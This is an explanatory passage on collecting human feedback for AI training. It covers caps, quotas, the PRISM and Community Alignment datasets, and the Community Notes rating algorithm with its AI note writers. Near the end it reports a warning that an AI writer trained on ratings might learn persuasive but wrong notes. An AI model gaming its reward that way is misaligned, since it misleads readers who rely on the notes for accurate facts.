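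Users' messages often contain little evidence of their opinions. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's next message shows that the last answer disappointed them. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers they found unsatisfactory, and 17.8% of the messages followed such an answer. GPT-5.1 reached an average precision of about 26%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. The best of the other methods reached about 33%. One disappointed user had written only "SHORTER", which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary instruction. The dataset is small, but the result fits what Nam and colleagues found at Google. A model classed about 75% of all the developers' messages there as neutral and found a positive or negative signal in only about 8%, which is still 13 times as many turns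 as the developers rated.

A model may also miss a fault because it could not have found the fault itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They had a model revise each answer once with the complaint and once without it, and kept the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. A stronger model then judged each pair. It chose the revision that fixed the problem in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and 54% when a small one had, and it tended to favour changes of style.

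These percentages are uncertain because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on answers they had deliberately damaged, where the checks were much more reliable, and the judge was right in 55% and 81% of cases. In a further test, a model judged revisions correctly 88% of the time when it could have fixed the fault unaided, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. Complaints therefore seem most valuable where model-written labels are least reliable.

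Such labels can still improve a chatbot. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on BlenderBot 3 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used it to label messages that nobody had rated. In tests on a small version of the chatbot, training on these ratings alone raised the share of good answers from 83.3% to 85.1%, and training on the reward model's labels raised it to 89.5%. However, another reward model, trained partly on crowdworkers' judgements, classified the answers as good or bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the users who gave no ratings would have agreed that the answers improved.

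Model-written labels are safest when used alongside a random sample of real opinions. The company has a model label every conversation, asks a few hundred randomly chosen users what they thought, and uses the differences between their answers and the labels to correct the model's average. Survey statisticians call this a regression estimator. It removes the model's consistent errors and reduces the variance to 1 − r² times that of the sample alone, where r is the correlation between the labels and users' real opinions. With a correlation of 0.36, the labels make 400 replies as informative as 460. With a correlation of 0.65, they make them as informative as about 690, provided that the correlation is as high among silent users as among those who gave ratings.

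## Choosing who gives feedback

A developer can also tackle over-representation while collecting the data, by limiting how much each person gives or by deciding whom to ask.

### Caps

A cap limits the number of comparisons one person can contribute. Suppose one person would give 500 comparisons and another would give five. Without a cap, the first person has 100 times as much influence as the second. A cap of 20 reduces that to four times. A cap of five would make their influence equal, but the developer would have 10 comparisons instead of 505.

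A seemingly strict cap may still be too loose, because most people give so little feedback. In the running example of 10,000 people, 1,000 active people would give 86 comparisons each, 1,000 others would give six each, and 8,000 would give one each.

| Cap | Comparisons collected | Active group's share | Share for A | People needed for 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 86% | 66.5% | 10,000 |
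| 20 | 34,000 | 59% | 59.7% | 29,000 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 30% | 52.5% | 50,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 17% | 49.2% | 83,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 47.5% | 100,000 |

Style B, which most people prefer, wins only if the cap is one or two. With a cap that low, the developer either loses almost nine tenths of the data or has to find eight to ten times as many people.

A cap on comparisons per worker makes most sense before collection, when the developer can spend the money it saves on new people. But new people cost more if they need training. Suppose training a worker costs as much as 50 comparisons. Then collecting 10,000 comparisons from 20 workers costs as much as 11,000 would without training, while collecting them from 500 workers, capped at 20 each, costs as much as 35,000.

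The extra money may still be well spent. If two judgements of the same kind by one person have a correlation of 0.1, the comparisons from 20 workers provide about as much information as 200 independent judgements, and those from 500 workers provide as much as about 3,400. The developer pays about three times as much for 17 times the information. The cap becomes poor value only if the correlation is below about 0.005, which might be true of careless mistakes but is unlikely to be true of tastes.

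A cap on each person's contributions also removes people just as they get good at the work. This is a serious loss when they apply a company's long instructions or check computer code, since someone who has done the task 500 times may well make fewer mistakes. It matters much less when the company wants to know which style people like, because people don't need practice to have a preference. A developer could therefore cap style comparisons and let experienced workers continue with other tasks.

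### Quotas and random recruitment

A quota fixes how many people from each group take part, and the recruiter accepts volunteers until every group is full. A quota doesn't limit how much feedback each person gives, so it works best together with a cap on comparisons per person. If a company recruits 50 daily users and 50 occasional ones, but each daily user gives nine times as many comparisons, daily users still supply 90% of the data.

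The main difficulty is finding people who don't usually volunteer. Suppose a company wants feedback from 100 heavy users and 900 others, and 20% of heavy users accept an invitation but only 1% of the others do. The company would have to send 500 invitations to heavy users and 90,000 to the others. The 900 who accept may also be unusual, and this is hard to see if the company fills a quota by replacing each person who refuses with the next volunteer.

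If the company instead draws names at random from its full list of users, it can see who refuses, but recruitment costs more per person.

PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues used to test their lottery, combined quotas with a fixed workload. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched the UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. Outside those two countries, Prolific's workers are mostly in Europe and North America, and a few countries dominate the workforce on some continents. To stop these larger groups from filling the dataset, the team ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world similar representation.

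The PRISM team asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. The participants had 8,011 conversations in total. If nobody had more than six, the most active 10% of participants had at most 11% of the conversations. Spreading the conversations this evenly was cheap at PRISM's scale. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, which came to about £16,000 for all participants. But the participants were still all English-speaking crowdworkers, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

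### Whether the choice of people changes the result

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much it matters who gives feedback. They drew imaginary committees at random from the American participants, let each committee choose its favourite of 21 models by average rating, and measured how much the wider sample liked that model. They then repeated the test in the UK.

Committees of 10, 20 and 50 people were more likely than committees of 100 to pick a model that the population rated poorly. In the US, committees of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than mixed committees of the same size. Committees of 100 white people seemed to make better choices for the population on average, but worse choices for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white committees.

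Even a perfectly chosen group of people giving feedback could not have pleased everyone. The American participants saw up to four models at a time, and the most popular model was their favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared.

The models' ranking also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, one of Meta's Llama models was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, since random groups of 100 people also disagreed a lot about the top ten.

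OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena when the team ranked both sets of models with the same method. PRISM and Arena had different participants, but they also had different questions, and PRISM's models were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from recruitment.

Recruitment also affected what people asked about in PRISM. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. About 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. A cap on conversations per person therefore also limits how much of the dataset one person's interests can fill.

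### Varied people and similar answers

A broad group of contributors helps little if they all have to choose between nearly identical answers. For example, someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement may want a reply that draws on their faith, but their choice cannot show this if every reply is secular.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared the answers people prefer with the answers language models give. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. In every country, people's preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between economic security and self-expression. But when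 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Developers usually generate the answers for a comparison independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included one reflecting traditional values. When researchers instead told a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

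Zhang and colleagues tested what a system could learn from three sets of answers to PRISM's opening prompts. In the first set, a single Llama model wrote each answer independently. The second was PRISM's original set, from 21 models. In the third, the same Llama model wrote varied answers together. GPT-4o then chose the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, such as traditionalism, and the team trained models on those choices.

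Models trained with either set of independent answers, including the set from 21 models, expressed the chosen value hardly more often than before. Models trained with the varied answers, which all came from one model, beat the original model on that value in about 70–90% of comparisons.

GPT-4o replaced PRISM's participants as the judge in this experiment and also judged the trained models, so the results don't show what the participants wanted. But they show that even a judge that always favoured traditional answers could barely have taught this preference through PRISM's answers, and a mixed group of people would find it harder still.

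The team used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. They hired people through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The median was 67 comparisons per person and the mean was 65. When a few people give far more than everyone else, the mean is usually well above the median, as on 3D Arena, where it was almost twice as high. The work was therefore probably spread fairly evenly, although these two figures can't prove it.

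The dataset as a whole does not match any population. Only 2,215 of its contributors belong to subsets that the team balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so a developer who trains on the full dataset loses that balance. Varying the answers also gives the developer more influence, because someone has to decide which differences matter. That choice can change which answer wins, as it did with the electric-car survey.

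### Testing on new people

A developer can check the result on people who took no part, however it recruits contributors. To do this for InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors, did not give them the screening test, and used none of their judgements in training. Ouyang and colleagues report that these contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had produced the training data.

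Unscreened newcomers agreed with each other at least as much as the original team did, which is mildly reassuring about the effect of replacing practised workers. But high agreement doesn't show that their judgments are accurate, because people who all follow a crude rule, such as choosing the longer answer, will also agree very often.

The two percentages also don't show that the groups wanted the same thing. Suppose that 85% of one group prefer answer A and 85% of the other prefer answer B. Within each group, two people will agree about 75% of the time, but two people from different groups will agree only about 26% of the time.

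Two other results are better evidence. The held-out contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. OpenAI also split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of those in the fifth group, so only a small part of what the models learned was specific to individual contractors.

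However, all these people came from the same few vendors, so the test is weak evidence about anyone else. To find out whether heavy users distort a reward model, a company would have to train the model on feedback from heavy users and test it on feedback from people who seldom give any, instead of splitting its contributors at random.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Twitter deals with unrepresentative volunteers through Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors rate one another's notes on misleading posts as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm selects which notes to show to everyone.

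Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula at its centre:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The number μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term, the rater's viewpoint f_u multiplied by the note's slant f_n, is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. The 2022 version showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

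Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u is 0), and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. All 90 raters on one side call a note helpful, and all 10 on the other side call it unhelpful. With 90% approval, the note would have passed Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84%. But the formula fits these ratings with i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note scores 0.2 and stays hidden. If both sides had called it helpful, f_n would be 0 and i_n would be 0.7, so the note would appear.

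In practice the numbers are smaller, because the algorithm minimises

loss = Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²),

summed over all the ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared views wherever it can.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on a random sample of Twitter users who were not in the programme. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, including the 84% rule. The gain was about ten points for Republicans, whom vote-counting had served worse.

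### Whether this limits prolific raters

The formula limits the influence of one-sided raters, but not of prolific ones. The loss has one term per rating, just as a reward model's loss has one term per comparison. Each person counts only once on any note, but someone who rates 10,000 notes affects 10,000 results.

The 2022 version even excluded the least active people by ignoring anyone with fewer than ten ratings. That rule and a minimum of five ratings per note left 3,261 of 7,544 raters. A further filter, aimed mainly at people whose early ratings had too often differed from the algorithm's provisional verdict, removed about half of the remaining raters and ratings. According to *contributor scores*, a page of the Community Notes documentation, the system gives more weight to people who are good at predicting what those with other viewpoints will find helpful. This weighting does not reduce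 the influence of someone who is good at this and rates all day.

Active raters could also share a taste unrelated to the viewpoints in the formula. The 2022 version placed everyone on a single scale. If the most active raters on both sides liked notes with many links and casual raters didn't, the algorithm would treat the active raters' approval as agreement across the divide and count it towards those notes' helpfulness.

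*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 184 million Community Notes ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 20% of the 1.3 million raters gave 80% of them. That share is lower than on Twitter in 2009 (about 93%) and higher than on Arena, where the power law suggests about 59%.

The busiest raters also seemed more partisan. The researchers inferred each person's leaning from whether they defended or criticised posts by Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth fell into two more sharply separated camps than less active people did. Some of this difference may come from measurement, because a leaning estimated from thousands of ratings has less random error than one estimated from 30.

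Nudo and colleagues then reran the published algorithm without the ten most active of the 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes it had shown, 4,587 (3%) disappeared. However, they compared this result with the full data, not with a run that removed the same number of ratings at random. Some notes may therefore have disappeared because they had fewer ratings, not because those ten people had unusual opinions. The researchers suggest that Community Notes could cap each person's activity or give hyperactive users less weight.

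Even the protection against one-sided raters is incomplete. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could keep helpful notes hidden. Requiring agreement between two sides gives each side something like a veto. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) criticizes the model for giving all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and proposes giving more to consistent raters. This might make manipulation harder, but a consistent rater could still gain influence by rating more.

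Applying the formula to chatbot answers would also change what a developer measures. In the running example, suppose the formula placed the active group and everyone else at equal distances on opposite sides. Style A would then score as if the two groups were the same size. Its score would be 57.5%, the average of 70% and 45%, and it would beat B although most people prefer B. Looking for agreement across a divide suits political questions, where a company may want an answer that both sides accept, but it is a poor way to find out which style most people like.

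### Training an AI system on the ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them, and training the systems on the ratings. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a new note. The developer would put these predicted ratings into the formula to calculate i_n, and use that as the reward. A note would therefore earn a high reward by appealing to both sides, not just to whichever side rated more.

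Simulating raters could also limit the influence of prolific raters, because the developer would decide how many of each kind to include. But the reward model's predictions would be least reliable for people who rarely rate, since it would have little data about them.

Li and colleagues warned that a system trained this way might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggested also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach. They worried too that AI systems could produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate, and that people might stop writing their own.

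X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes reaching the public each day had risen by 86% a year later. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the most productive AI writer, which uses two versions of the Grok language model, one of which was trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. In June 2026 the writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

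These results show that volunteers often approve of AI-written notes, but not how much the training contributed. The AI writer also predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, discards weak drafts before submitting them, and deletes notes after as few as three ratings if they seem likely to fail, which alone would save many ratings. Miller and colleagues describe the training only briefly, so it is unclear whether the reward was the predicted i_n that Li and colleagues proposed.

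Outside evaluations of AI writers have had mixed results. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by a US think tank, found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each successful note and human writers needed 908. But *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of a different AI writer, found that 13% of the AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes. The AI writer tended to submit its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. It still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers.

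X gives each AI writer a daily quota of notes based on its success rate. This rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the writer's recent notes that count towards the quota. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. The quota saves volunteers' time, but it also rewards AI writers for pleasing the people who rate most often. If these frequent raters' tastes differ from other people's in ways that the formula misses, both the training and the quota will favour notes written for them.
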